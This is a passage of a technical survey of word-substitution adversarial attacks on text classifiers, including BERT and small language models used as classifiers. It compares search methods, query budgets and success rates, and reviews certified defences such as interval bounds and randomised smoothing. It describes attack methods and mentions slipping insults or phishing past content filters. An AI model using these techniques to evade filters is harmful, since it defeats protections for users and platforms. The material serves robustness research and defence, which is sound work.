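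The search becomes impractical as the number of totals grows, because the table may need an entry for every combination of their values. A classifier that depends on two totals needs a table of pairs, with up to 3 billion entries for the same review. A 3-SAT network has a separate total for each clause. Each total only runs from 0 to 3, but a hundred clauses give 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, possible combinations. Classifiers that use embeddings with hundreds of coordinates are closer to this case than to the case with a single total.

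### Decision trees and short windows

A decision tree classifies a text through a series of yes-or-no tests, where each result determines the next test. A free binary decision diagram is a more general form in which branches may rejoin, but no path repeats a test. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is in P for these diagrams.

Suppose each question asks whether the attacker has swapped a particular word. The algorithm can work backwards from the final labels, computing the fewest swaps needed to get from each node to the label the attacker wants. This count is zero at a final node with that label and infinite at any other final node. At an earlier node, it is the smaller of the count for the branch that the original text takes and one plus the count for the other branch. The count at the starting node is the fewest swaps that flip the label. The ban on repeated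 questions is essential, because a path could otherwise require the same word to be swapped at one point and unswapped at another.

Combining several trees removes this advantage. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* reports that the search is hard for ensembles, which are groups of models that vote. A small tree can check one clause of a 3-SAT formula. If a hundred such trees, one for each clause, vote together with 99 trees that always vote against the attacker, the attacker wins a majority only by satisfying all hundred clauses.

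The same overview lists monotonic classifiers, in which a change in the right direction never hurts the attack, among the easy cases. For these classifiers, it is easy to find an attack in which every swap is needed. The attacker swaps every word, then undoes the swaps one at a time wherever the label stays flipped. Finding the attack with the fewest swaps is not always easy, since the set-cover network is also monotonic.

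An attacker can also use a table to find the best substitutions when the model scores each pair of neighbouring words and adds up the scores. This is a standard use of a method that Andrew Viterbi published in 1967. For each position, each allowed word there and each number of swaps so far, the attacker records only the best score. With five alternatives per word and up to 53 swaps, the table for a 215-word review has 69,660 entries. If the model scores longer groups of neighbouring words, each extra word in the group makes the table six times larger.

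This method doesn't generally work for convolutional networks, although they also process short windows. Because of max-pooling, the table would have to record the highest value so far for all features at once. In the set-cover network, the smallest attack is hard to find even though each window is a single word.

### Diminishing returns and greedy search

Where no exact method is fast, greedy search may still come close. Lei and colleagues define f(S) as the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in S. A larger set never lowers f, because the attacker can leave the extra words alone. The function is submodular if an extra position adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains it:

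f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y) whenever Y contains X but not i.

If f is submodular, greedy search with m changes achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved this in 1978. Suppose greedy search has reached a set A. Adding all m positions of the best attack to A would raise the score at least to the optimum. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each position to A separately sum to at least the remaining gap, so at least one position closes at least 1/m of that gap. The greedy choice does at least as well. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

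Greedy search's guarantee applies to the score and doesn't ensure that the label flips. The film review scores 0.83 for "favourable" and so 0.17 for "unfavourable". If four swaps can raise the latter to 0.60, greedy search with m = 4 closes at least 68% of the gap, which guarantees a score of only 0.46. That isn't enough to flip the label, although a successful attack with four swaps exists. If the attacker may continue to six swaps, the guaranteed score rises to 0.52, which is enough.

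### Which networks have diminishing returns

Lei and colleagues state submodularity theorems for two simplified text classifiers. The convolutional classifier has no dropout (random switching-off of units) and no softmax layer (the step that turns scores into probabilities). Its windows don't overlap, its final layer has no negative weights, and no replacement lowers the response of any filter (the part of the network that computes one feature). The recurrent classifier's state is a single number, which each word changes from h to φ(wh + u), where u depends on the word. Its output is y times the last state. The theorem requires w and y to be positive and φ to be non-decreasing and concave.

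The theorem about convolutional networks is too broad as stated. It is correct if each window holds one word and each word has one alternative, which covers the set-cover network, but it can fail with two-word windows. For example, a single filter can compute ReLU(a + b − 1), where a changes from 0 to 1 when the attacker replaces the first word, and b does the same for the second. Either replacement alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 1, so the second replacement adds more than the first. This network meets every condition of the theorem. According to the proof, wider windows work in essentially the same way as single words, but that would be true only if the attacker replaced whole windows at a time.

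Allowing several alternatives per word causes another problem, even in one-word windows. Suppose "charming" can become "quaint", which activates features A and B, or "twee", which activates C. Replacing "clever" activates A, and replacing "slow" activates B. All three features have equal weight. If the attacker can change only "charming", the best score is two features, and allowing a change to "clever" as well doesn't raise it. If the attacker can change both "charming" and "slow", the best score is still two, but also allowing a change to "clever" raises it to three.

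One can repair the theorem by treating every replacement word as a separate item and allowing at most one item per position. For one-word windows, the score is then submodular in the chosen items. But Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey showed in a second 1978 paper that, with at most one item per position, greedy search guarantees only half of the best possible gain instead of 63%. For example, the first word might be able to activate feature A or B, and the second only A. If greedy search happens to choose A for the first word, it ends with one feature where two were possible.

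The recurrent theorem holds, but it requires φ to be concave, which excludes most common choices. ReLU is convex, and tanh and sigmoid are concave only for positive inputs. Attacking this network doesn't require greedy search, though. A higher state is never worse for the attacker, so recording the highest state reachable at each word for each number of swaps used gives the exact optimum, whether or not φ is concave. For the 215-word review and up to 53 swaps, this table has about 11,600 entries.

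Neither theorem covers the networks that Lei and colleagues tested. Their convolutional network had three-word windows and used dropout even while classifying, and their recurrent network had 512 hidden units.

### Increasing returns in BERT

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a case in which BERT violates diminishing returns. The attacker wants BERT to label an IMDB review "negative". Substituting the word "get" raises the probability of that label by 2.92 millionths in the original text, but by 4.77 millionths if the replacement "cinema" is already in place.

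They then tested 100 texts from each of three datasets, using BERT for one dataset and older networks for the other two. They found a submodular score for only one of the 300 texts, and conclude that the score in word-level attacks is almost surely not submodular. The test is strict because a single violation of any size disqualifies a text.

A violation also doesn't make a search hard. Some classifiers add up word weights and convert the total into a probability with the usual S-shaped curve. When that probability is very small, each swap multiplies it by a roughly constant factor, so returns increase, but sorting the swaps still finds the best attack. In the BERT example, this multiplication alone would raise the gain from 2.92 to about 3.20 millionths, so most of the increase to 4.77 must come from a real interaction between the two words.

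When diminishing returns fail only mildly, greedy search keeps a weaker guarantee. Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe showed in 2011 that this guarantee depends on the ratio of the sum of the separate gains to the joint gain. If the ratio never falls below some number γ (at most 1), greedy search for a non-decreasing score achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible gain. For "get" and "cinema", the separate gains add up to 5.24 millionths and the joint gain is 7.09 millionths, a ratio of 0.74. If no other combination had a lower ratio, greedy search would be guaranteed about 52% of the best possible gain. But one pair isn't enough to establish the lowest ratio, and checking every combination would take longer than the attack.

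Liu and colleagues prove a bound for local search, a more thorough method that can also undo a replacement or exchange it for another. If the score is submodular, local search guarantees at least a third of the optimum, or half if some word has more than two alternatives. If the score isn't submodular, the bound shrinks with the size of the violations and the number of words involved, and can become useless. For one short film review, they calculated a guaranteed score close to 0.5, the point at which the label flips. But this calculation required enumerating every possible version of the review, which already reveals the best attack. The bound doesn't cover plain greedy search, which had consistently lower success rates in their experiments.

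With no limit on the violations, greedy search is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the best single swap. That guarantee is useless in the network with the filter ReLU(a + b − 1), because neither swap helps alone. The gradient doesn't help either, since ReLU is flat at that point. An attacker who tries every pair of swaps will find the attack, and a 215-word review with five alternatives per word has 575,125 such pairs.

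## How close practical attacks come to the best possible

Greedy search has few theoretical guarantees on a network like BERT, so researchers can find out how well it works only by experiment. They have compared search methods with one another and, in a few cases, with the true optimum.

### Search strategies and their cost

The work for an attacker who can see the classifier's scores is measured in queries, each of which runs the classifier on one altered text. The common strategy that needs the fewest queries ranks the words first. TextFooler, a widely used attack from 2019, deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score for the correct label falls. It then works down the ranking, giving each word the replacement that lowers that score most, until the label flips. It never returns to a word it has already handled. For a 215-word review with five alternatives per word, the ranking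 takes 215 queries and each replaced word takes five more, so changing ten words takes 265 queries.

Plain greedy search tests every replacement at every position before each change, which takes 1,075 queries for the first change and 4,270 for all four. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts at each step, so a swap that looks second-best at first can still lead to the best result. With eight texts in the beam, four changes take up to 26,635 queries.

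Population-based methods work on a group of altered texts, typically 60. A genetic algorithm combines pairs of them, choosing high-scoring texts more often. Particle swarm optimisation moves each text towards its own best earlier version and the best version in the group. Both methods can keep improving a text where greedy search would get stuck. But particle swarm optimisation tests every one-word replacement in every text, so one round on the 215-word review can take 64,500 queries.

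Many services return only a label, so an attacker can't tell whether a swap helped unless it flips the label. Most label-only attacks therefore start by swapping random words until the label flips, which usually leaves the text badly mangled. They then spend their remaining queries restoring original words or finding closer synonyms while keeping the label flipped.

### Success against queries

New attacks often come with a new list of allowed words, so a higher success rate may have nothing to do with the search method. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) kept the lists fixed and varied only the search. The table gives its results for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews. The narrow list contains near neighbours in a word embedding, and the broad one comes from HowNet, a database that groups words by units of meaning. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

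| Search method | Narrow list: success | Queries | Broad list: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search (8 texts) | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

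With the broad list, particle swarm needs 171 times as many queries as the simple ranking and raises the success rate by less than five percentage points. Even an attacker who goes through the words in random order fools BERT on 72% of the reviews. Thorough search matters more on the narrow list, where particle swarm succeeds on 47% and the ranking on 34%. But for every method, switching to the broad list raises the success rate far more than a better search does.

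The genetic algorithm used more queries than the wider beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and word list that Yoo and colleagues tested, and it had a higher success rate in only one.

Methods that make more queries also change fewer words. Among reviews that every method successfully attacked with the broad list, beam search replaced 2.4% of the words, plain greedy search replaced 2.5%, and a ranking method similar to the one in TextFooler replaced 4.7%.

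Yang and colleagues found larger differences on IMDB. They attacked 1,000 reviews that BERT had classified correctly, gave every method the same candidate words and accepted only attacks that changed less than a quarter of the text. TextFooler succeeded on 71.4% of the reviews, particle swarm on 87.1% and their own method on 89.9%. Their method resembles beam search, but it also searches ahead before each step for the position with the most promising next change.

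The beam-like method's successful attacks changed an average of 4.52 words, or 2.9% of the text, compared with 4.3% for particle swarm and 8.5% for TextFooler. Each method's average covers only the reviews it attacked successfully. The beam-like method needed fewer swaps than either rival for 498 reviews. On MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, it did so for only 30 of its 621 successes, as a twenty-word sentence leaves little room for improvement.

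### Comparison with the true minimum

These comparisons rank the methods but don't show how far the best one is from the optimum. Tomonari, Nishino and Yamamoto (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Text Classification Models Using Mathematical Optimization*, computed the optimum for a small network. They wrote the attack as an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and ran a commercial solver on it.

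Each allowed word gets a variable that is 1 if the attack uses the word and 0 otherwise. Exactly one word per position must be chosen, the wrong label must win, and the solver minimises the number of replacements. The network's linear layers fit into this format directly, but the ReLU units need a small trick. For a unit whose input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the program adds a variable a, which is 0 or 1, and requires the output y to satisfy

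y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u × a and y ≤ x − l × (1 − a).

These conditions force y to equal x when a is 1 and to be 0 when a is 0. The solver thus sets each unit to on or off, and ends with a proof that no attack uses fewer swaps than the one it found.

The solver took at most a few seconds per text. The smallest successful attack changed an average of 1.99 words on SST2, a set of short film-review snippets, and 4.81 on IMDB. TextFooler reduced the network's accuracy to the same level as the exact method did, 28% on SST2 and zero on IMDB, so it apparently found a fooling text wherever one existed. However, it made unnecessary swaps, up to about three per text on SST2 and up to about fifteen on IMDB, according to the plots.

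In one of their examples, the network labelled "an occasionally funny but overall limp fish-out-of-water story" as negative. Replacing "funny" with "hilarious" was enough to flip the label, but TextFooler replaced "occasionally", "overall" and "story" instead. It ranks words by how much removing them changes the network's output, which can be a poor guide to the effect of a synonym.

The method can't be applied directly to BERT. It requires a network made only of linear and piecewise-linear steps, but a transformer multiplies computed values by one another and uses exponentials to calculate its attention weights. Many short linear pieces could approximate those steps, but the size of the problem would still be an obstacle. Tomonari and colleagues tested a network that represents each word by two numbers and has 64 ReLU units. The standard BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 comparable units per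 word, or almost eight million for a 215-word review. In the worst case, each extra on-or-off variable doubles the solver's work.

When only a few word swaps are allowed, exhaustive search can find the best possible attack on BERT. Yang and colleagues tried this on 200 MR sentences and found a fooling text with at most four swaps for 67.5% of them. Under the 25% limit, which allows four swaps in a sentence of average length, their beam-like search succeeded on 65.0% of MR sentences, particle swarm on 60.7% and TextFooler on 33.8%. The samples and exact swap limits differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good heuristic misses few of the attacks that exist on short texts, while TextFooler misses about half.

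This is consistent with its perfect record against the small network, where it could change any number of words. Optimisation improves on a crude search only when the number of word changes is tightly limited.

### How common fooling texts are

The beam-like attack fooled BERT on 89.9% of the IMDB reviews, but random substitutions seldom do. Yang and colleagues estimated by sampling that, for 90.66% of the reviews, BERT correctly labeled more than nine out of ten random versions with at most a quarter of the words changed.

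They use this to explain why BERT copes with ordinary variation in wording but fails under attack. If writers chose among synonyms at random, they would seldom hit on a combination that fools the model.

A failure rate just under 10% would be disastrous for a defender. If a share p of all versions fools the classifier, an attacker who picks versions at random needs 1/p tries on average and succeeds within k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

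| Share of versions that fool | Average number of tries | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,302 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | about 2.3 million |

Even if a review keeps its label in 99% of random versions, random sampling finds one that changes the label after 100 tries on average. That is fewer than the 215 queries TextFooler uses to rank words before it changes any. Random sampling becomes impractical only when far fewer than 1% of versions change the label, and even then a search guided by scores can still succeed.

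Blind sampling finds low-quality attacks because there are far more ways to change many words than to change few. If every position in a 215-word review has five alternatives and the limit is 53 changes, about 93% of all permitted versions use the full 53. A fooling text found at random will therefore nearly always have 53 changes, while the directed search succeeds with four or five.

Label-only attacks start by substituting words at random to find a text that fools the classifier, so their success rates show how well random substitution works. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave five label-only attacks the same random starting procedure. All five had the same success rate, because once an attack has found a fooling text, it can only improve that text. Against BERT on IMDB, with no fixed cap on the number of changed words, the random start succeeded on 87.3% of reviews within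 400 queries and on 93.3% within 1,000. TextFooler, which uses the classifier's scores, succeeded on 40.3% and 75.0% with the same query budgets.

The five attacks differ in how well they reduce the number of changed words in the starting text. With 400 queries, an older genetic method left 22.9% of the words changed, while the new method, LBA, left 4.2%. LBA makes random changes at the positions that the starting text altered, and is more likely to pick positions that have often flipped the label before. It usually accepts changes that improve the text but sometimes accepts a worse one. It rejects many candidates before querying the classifier, which saves queries for the promising ones.

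### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

All these success rates are valid only if the correct label stays the same, which the search can't check. TextFooler turned "paper thin supporting characters" into "paper lean favours qualities", an example that *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras) takes from an earlier experiment. If a word swap changes what a review says about the film, the classifier's new label may be correct, which would mean the attack didn't fool it.

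Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered texts per attack and dataset. On IMDB, the volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of LBA's texts but only 64.4% of the genetic method's. On the one-sentence MR reviews, no attack did better than 70.4%. Some errors would occur with unaltered sentences too. GPT-4o, their second judge, labelled 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly, compared with 66.2% of LBA's versions. Multiplying LBA's success rate by the volunteers' agreement gives a rough rate of valid attacks. For the budgets used in that test, this lowers LBA's rate from 93.6% to about 66% on MR and from 88.8% to about 80% on IMDB. The objection is therefore serious for short texts, where one swapped word may carry the whole opinion, but it removes only a small part of the success on long ones.

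Minimising the number of swaps helps preserve meaning a little. Native speakers rated the IMDB attacks of Tomonari and colleagues for similarity of meaning on a scale from 1 to 4. The exact minimum attacks scored 2.37 and TextFooler's scored 2.16, so even an attack with the fewest possible swaps can noticeably distort the text.

Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* that the words an attack may substitute matter much more than its search method. They reran eight attacks against BERT on AG News, a set of short news items sorted into four topics. TextFooler succeeded on 50.6% of the items with its original word list, 8.3% with a list designed to keep changes inconspicuous, and 85.2% with a permissive one. The corresponding rates for particle swarm were 56.8%, 25.6% and 94.0%. These figures support the argument, although with the strict list particle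 swarm still succeeded about three times as often as TextFooler. The permissive list takes any words that a language model rates as plausible in the context. Such a model may well rate "dull" as a plausible replacement for "charming", so many of those successes probably change the text's meaning and aren't valid attacks.

People may also notice that a text is odd even when they understand it. In the experiment from which Tonni and colleagues took their example, judges saw an even mix of real review sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler. They identified 69.2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy argued in 2023 that for an attack to be effective on a system that deals with people, the altered text must keep the original meaning and read naturally. For example, a phishing email in strange English may get past the filter but fail to convince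 its victim.

Chen and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that real attackers often don't care whether anyone notices. Someone trying to get an insult past a content filter can accept clumsy wording, but readers must still understand the insult. The argument therefore answers the complaint about unnatural text but not the one about meaning. How many attacks count as successful depends on the attacker's purpose. A strict word list makes the measurement more accurate, but a real attacker can ignore the list, read the candidates and pick one that works.

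### One-word attacks and language models as classifiers

Many successful attacks on BERT change only one word. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that 49% of TextFooler's successes on MR changed one word, as did 66% of those by CLARE, an attack that uses a language model to suggest replacements. They then built an attack that never changes more than one. It uses the classifier's gradients to find the 50 words that change the classification of the most sentences when placed in them, then tries each word at every position of a new sentence, which makes a thousand candidates for a twenty-word sentence. The attack succeeded on 93.5% of MR sentences and 82.7% of AG News items.

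These 50 words aren't synonyms of the words they replace. The attack selects the most similar and fluent of the candidates that succeed, so the objection about meaning is especially strong here. Still, the result shows that the combinatorial problem disappears once the attacker has prepared such a list, because anyone can search a short list for one word.

Large language models can also serve as classifiers, either after training on labelled examples (fine-tuning) or with only an instruction (zero-shot use). *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested label-only attacks on both kinds, with a limit of 100 queries per text. Its own attack looks for a small group of words such that, as long as they stay, random changes elsewhere rarely flip the label. It then replaces those words. The table shows this attack's success rates on MR, Yelp reviews and a Yahoo dataset.

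| Classifier | MR | Yelp | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 9.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 62.2% | 39.8% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, zero-shot | 44.1% | 16.1% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 32.1% | 3.9% | 46.2% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 harder to fool on all three datasets. Without it, the newer models were mostly easier to fool than BERT. Some of the successful attacks may not be valid. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the attack targets "hard" and "resist", and Liang and colleagues themselves note that changing these words destroys the positive sentiment.

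Guo and colleagues report much higher rates for language models. Within 50 queries, the random start flipped the label of 89.6% of MR sentences for Llama 2 7B, 96.6% for Vicuna 7B and 71.7% for GPT-4o mini. On Yelp, with 200 queries, the rates were 63.1%, 74.7% and 50.7%.

Both papers attack BERT on Yelp reviews, but LBA succeeds on 97.1% of them and Liang and colleagues' attack on 9.7%. The doubled query budget explains some of the gap, but the rules about changed words probably explain more. Liang and colleagues cap the share of words an attack may replace, and their successful attacks changed 1.0% of the words, or one or two in a 152-word review. LBA changed 8.2% of the words in its final texts, or about twelve. Against GPT-4o mini, it changed 22.3%, or about 34 words, and it is doubtful that most reviews would keep their meaning after so many changes.

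All the language models in these two papers are small or several generations old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures can't be applied to the largest current systems. An attacker who is free to choose the text can also overcome a low success rate with a modest number of queries. At 3.9%, the lowest rate in the table, it takes about 26 reviews on average to find one that works, or at most about 2,600 queries at 100 per review.

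## Proving that no substitution works

A defender who wants a guarantee has to rule out every text that would fool the classifier, while an attacker needs to find only one. Certification is coNP-hard for arbitrary networks, so worst-case hardness is an obstacle for the defender too, and the defender has less freedom to work around it. An attacker can rely on a search that usually succeeds, but a failed search proves little about whether a fooling text exists. TextFooler missed about half of the fooling texts that existed for short film-review sentences, so a better search may well find one for a sentence where TextFooler failed.

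A fast exact algorithm would probably help the defender more than the attacker, who can already find successful substitutions without one. The defender could check every text before relying on its label, or retrain the classifier on the worst version of each training text.

A defender can avoid the worst-case hardness by using a method that sometimes returns "don't know" but is always correct when it returns "safe", or by choosing a classifier that is easy to certify.

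### Checking every version

The simplest certificate comes from running the classifier on every version within the budget. Yang and colleagues measured how long it takes for BERT on IMDB reviews:

| Budget | Reviews with a fooling text | Average time to find one | Reviews certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 12.7% | 2.9 s | 87.3% | 3.1 s |
| 2 words | 25.9% | 3.4 s | 74.1% | 247 s |
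| 3 words | 38.5% | 8.0 s | 61.5% | 6,448 s |

The program stops at the first version of a review that fools the classifier, so finding one stays quick. Certifying a review means checking every version, and with up to three substitutions allowed, this took about 800 times as long, or an hour and three quarters per review. Yang and colleagues give no IMDB results for four substitutions because the runs took too long. If the time kept growing at a similar rate, each certificate would take a day or two.

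On the one-sentence MR reviews, by contrast, finding a fooling text took longer than certifying a sentence. With a budget of four, finding one took 257 seconds on average and certifying took 46. The certified sentences are probably shorter, so they have fewer versions to check and are less likely to have one that fools BERT.

Attacks that may change up to a quarter of the words fool BERT on about nine in ten IMDB reviews, so even a perfect method could certify at most about one in ten. More computing power would therefore not help much when attackers may change that many words, and the defender would need a different classifier to certify more reviews.

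Researchers usually compute certificates for unaltered test texts, but a deployed classifier may receive texts that someone has already altered. Certificates can still help there if the substitution sets are symmetric, so that "charming" may replace "quaint" whenever "quaint" may replace "charming". The original review is then an allowed version of the altered one. After a successful attack, the classifier gives the two versions different labels, so no correct method can certify the altered review. A service that held back every review it couldn't certify would therefore stop all attacks within the budget. With BERT and a budget of three, though, it would also hold back 38% of honest reviews and spend nearly two hours on each of the others.

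### Closing in on the safe radius

A defender who can't compute the maximum safe radius can try to bound it from above and below. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) describes a program that does this and can stop at any time with valid bounds. It first checks every version of the text with one changed word, then every version with two, and so on. Each round that finds no version that fools the classifier raises the lower bound. The program then runs an attack, which adds the most promising substitutions until the label changes and then restores the original words wherever a substitution contributed little. The number of words still changed is an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful attack.

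For one Yelp review and a convolutional network, the first round gave a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of 9, and by the third round both were 3. Sun and Ruan measure the distance to the nearest text that fools the network, so a distance of 3 means a maximum safe radius of 2.

With BERT, the bounds met by the second round for more than 850 of about 900 correctly classified texts. The program treats the bounds as having met when a version with the current number of changes fools the classifier, so nearly all of these texts were apparently quick to settle because one or two swaps were enough to fool it. Sun and Ruan limited the length of the texts and the number of synonyms because the lower bound still depends on checking every version.

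La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, instead measure the radius as a distance between word vectors. They find an upper bound with a tree search that tries replacements with a suitable part of speech. They find a lower bound by enclosing each curved function in the network between two straight lines, which lets them calculate limits on the output for a whole region of vectors at once. Because the limits hold for every point in the region, the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of allowed words.

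In some IMDB reviews, the certified region around a word was larger than the entire space of word vectors, which proves that no replacement for that word, related or not, could flip the label. However, these results came from vectors of only five or ten numbers, trained to capture little more than whether a word is positive or negative. On short review snippets, the average certified distance for one word fell from 27.8% of the space's diameter with five numbers per word to 0.2% with a hundred. GloVe, a widely used set of general-purpose word vectors, also gave 0.2% with a hundred numbers per word. A region that small probably contains no other word, so the certificate probably covers no real substitutions.

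### Intervals and points that are no word

Interval bound propagation is a simpler way to cover a whole region. It takes the lowest and highest possible values of each number in the input and carries these bounds through the network layer by layer.

Suppose a network represents "charming" by the numbers (1, 0) and "quaint" by (0, 1), and the attacker may swap one for the other. The method lets both numbers, a and b, range from 0 to 1, which gives a square with the two words at opposite corners. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(a − b). Since a − b ranges from −1 (when a = 0 and b = 1) to 1 (when a = 1 and b = 0), the unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit computes ReLU(b − a) and has the same interval. If the score is the sum of the two units minus 0.5, and a positive score means "favourable", the calculated score lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Both words actually score 0.5, so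 the swap can't change the label, but the method can't certify this because the calculated interval includes negative scores.

Part of the excess arises because the method treats the two units as independent. They can't both equal 1, so no point in the square actually scores more than 0.5. A more careful calculation would correct the upper end of the range but not the lower end, because the point (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two words, does score −0.5. An attacker can't use this point, since it corresponds to no word. But a convex region contains the line segment between any two of its points, so every convex region that includes both words also includes this point. So no method that certifies a convex region of vectors can certify this text, however precise its arithmetic.

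Yang and colleagues raise this objection to interval methods, and La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that their own certified regions include meaningless texts.

In return, the method is very fast. One pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, however many versions the text has. The intervals tend to widen at every layer, so the method works best on networks trained to keep them narrow. Two groups, led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang, trained text classifiers this way in 2019. Ye and colleagues tested both approaches on IMDB with small convolutional networks, allowing the attacker to change every word that had a listed synonym. The certified accuracy, which is the share of all test texts that the classifier labels correctly and the method certifies, was 79.7% and 78.7%, respectively.

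The training makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary text. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, report that the training lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89.7% to 81.7% for a convolutional network and from 89.1% to 77.6% for a recurrent network. BERT poses a further problem because it splits many words into pieces, whereas Ye and colleagues note that these interval methods need whole-word vectors as input.

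### Certifying an average of many runs

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with one that is easier to certify. In SAFER, the version by Ye and colleagues, the new classifier replaces each word of a review with one chosen at random from up to a hundred related words, which can include the original. It runs the old classifier on the result, repeats both steps many times and outputs the most frequent label. The method requires a list of the synonyms available to the attacker, but not access to the old classifier's internals, so it also works with BERT.

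If the attacker replaces "charming" with "quaint", the random choices at that position come from the set for "quaint" instead. The two sets overlap, so the new classifier still sees many of the same random versions. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the overlaps at the changed positions, each as a share of the set. Ye and colleagues prove that the attack can change the share of votes for any label by at most

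1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_r.

The leading label is safe if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice this amount, since the attack may take votes from one and give them to the other. With overlaps of 98%, three changed words can shift each label's share by at most 5.9 percentage points, so a lead of 12 points is enough. Words without a listed synonym don't reduce the product, which helps explain how the method can certify reviews in which the attacker may change every word.

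Nobody can compute the exact vote shares, because there are too many random versions. Ye and colleagues estimate them from 5,000 runs and require a safety margin, which is 4.6 points when there are two labels. If the estimated shares are 90% and 10%, the method can certify 23 changed words at 98% overlap. A text that doesn't meet the condition has at most a 1% chance of being certified by mistake, so a defender who certifies thousands of texts may issue some wrong certificates. The guarantee also applies to the exact vote shares, whereas a deployed system estimates its labels from a limited number of runs and may get a close vote wrong.

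The size of the word sets involves a compromise. Larger sets overlap more, but the random versions stray further from the original review. With a convolutional network on IMDB, Ye and colleagues found:

| Largest set size | Accuracy on unaltered text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

At a set size of 1,000, the method certifies nearly every text that the classifier labels correctly, but the classifier has become much worse. With BERT and sets of up to a hundred words, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, SAFER certified only 24.9% of texts with a convolutional network, and the two interval methods certified 14.0% and 12.4%.

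Ye and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot give a better bound, because some other classifier with the same shares would violate it. A better bound has to use more information about the network.

### Growth bounds and recent results

Bouri and Saoud use such information in a growth bound matrix, which limits how fast each output can change when each input number changes. Multiplying each limit by the distance that a substitution moves the input, then adding the results, gives a bound on the total change. Suppose this calculation shows that no swap can lower a long review's score by more than 0.02. If the review scores 0.83 and the threshold is 0.5, any 16 swaps leave its label unchanged. The bound assumes that every swap does as much damage as possible and that all the effects add up, so a review may keep its label after many more swaps than the bound guarantees.

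Bouri and Saoud use the matrix mainly in training, where they penalise large entries. In a recurrent network, the penalty reduced the sum of the entries from 96.5 to 45.3, and accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews rose from 89.1% to 89.6%. Training was also about eleven times faster than with interval bounds.

They report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB. The same figure appears in their results as the recurrent network's accuracy under one attack, particle swarm optimisation. It therefore measures how often that attack failed, not how many reviews the growth bound could certify.

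*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds limits on the network's curvature, which measures how quickly its rates of change themselves vary. The resulting guarantee is looser than the earlier one, although the paper describes it as tighter. The inequality it proves adds a curvature term to the earlier bound on the total change, which was already valid, so the extra term can only widen the range. A curvature limit could give a tighter bound if combined with the actual rates of change at the original text, instead of the largest rates possible anywhere. Separately from the certificate, penalising curvature may still help in training.

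Bouri and colleagues' headline figure, 90.7% certified robust accuracy on Yahoo questions, is again accuracy under the particle swarm attack. It can exceed the network's 63.3% accuracy on unaltered text because it covers only texts that the network labelled correctly before the attack. As a share of all texts, it is about 57%. They compare the 90.7% with 67.3% for the 2025 method, a figure taken from the earlier paper, where it appears to be a share of all texts. If so, the newer method is about ten points worse, although the comparison makes it look 23.4 points better. If the older figure also covers only correctly labelled texts, it converts to 49% of all texts, and the newer method is about eight points better.

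The figures below are published results for IMDB. The attack results for convolutional networks are the range across three attacks, and those for BERT use TextFooler. The S-GBT range is converted to a share of all texts.

| Classifier and defence | Unaltered text | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no defence | 89.7% | 0.6–2.6% | none reported |
| Convolutional, interval bounds (Jia) | 81.7% | 75.9–76.0% | 79.7% |
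| Convolutional, SAFER | 88.1% | none reported | 81.2% |
| Convolutional, growth bounds | 90.2% | 76.3–84.3% | none reported |
| Convolutional, S-GBT | 79.4% | about 64–73% | none reported |
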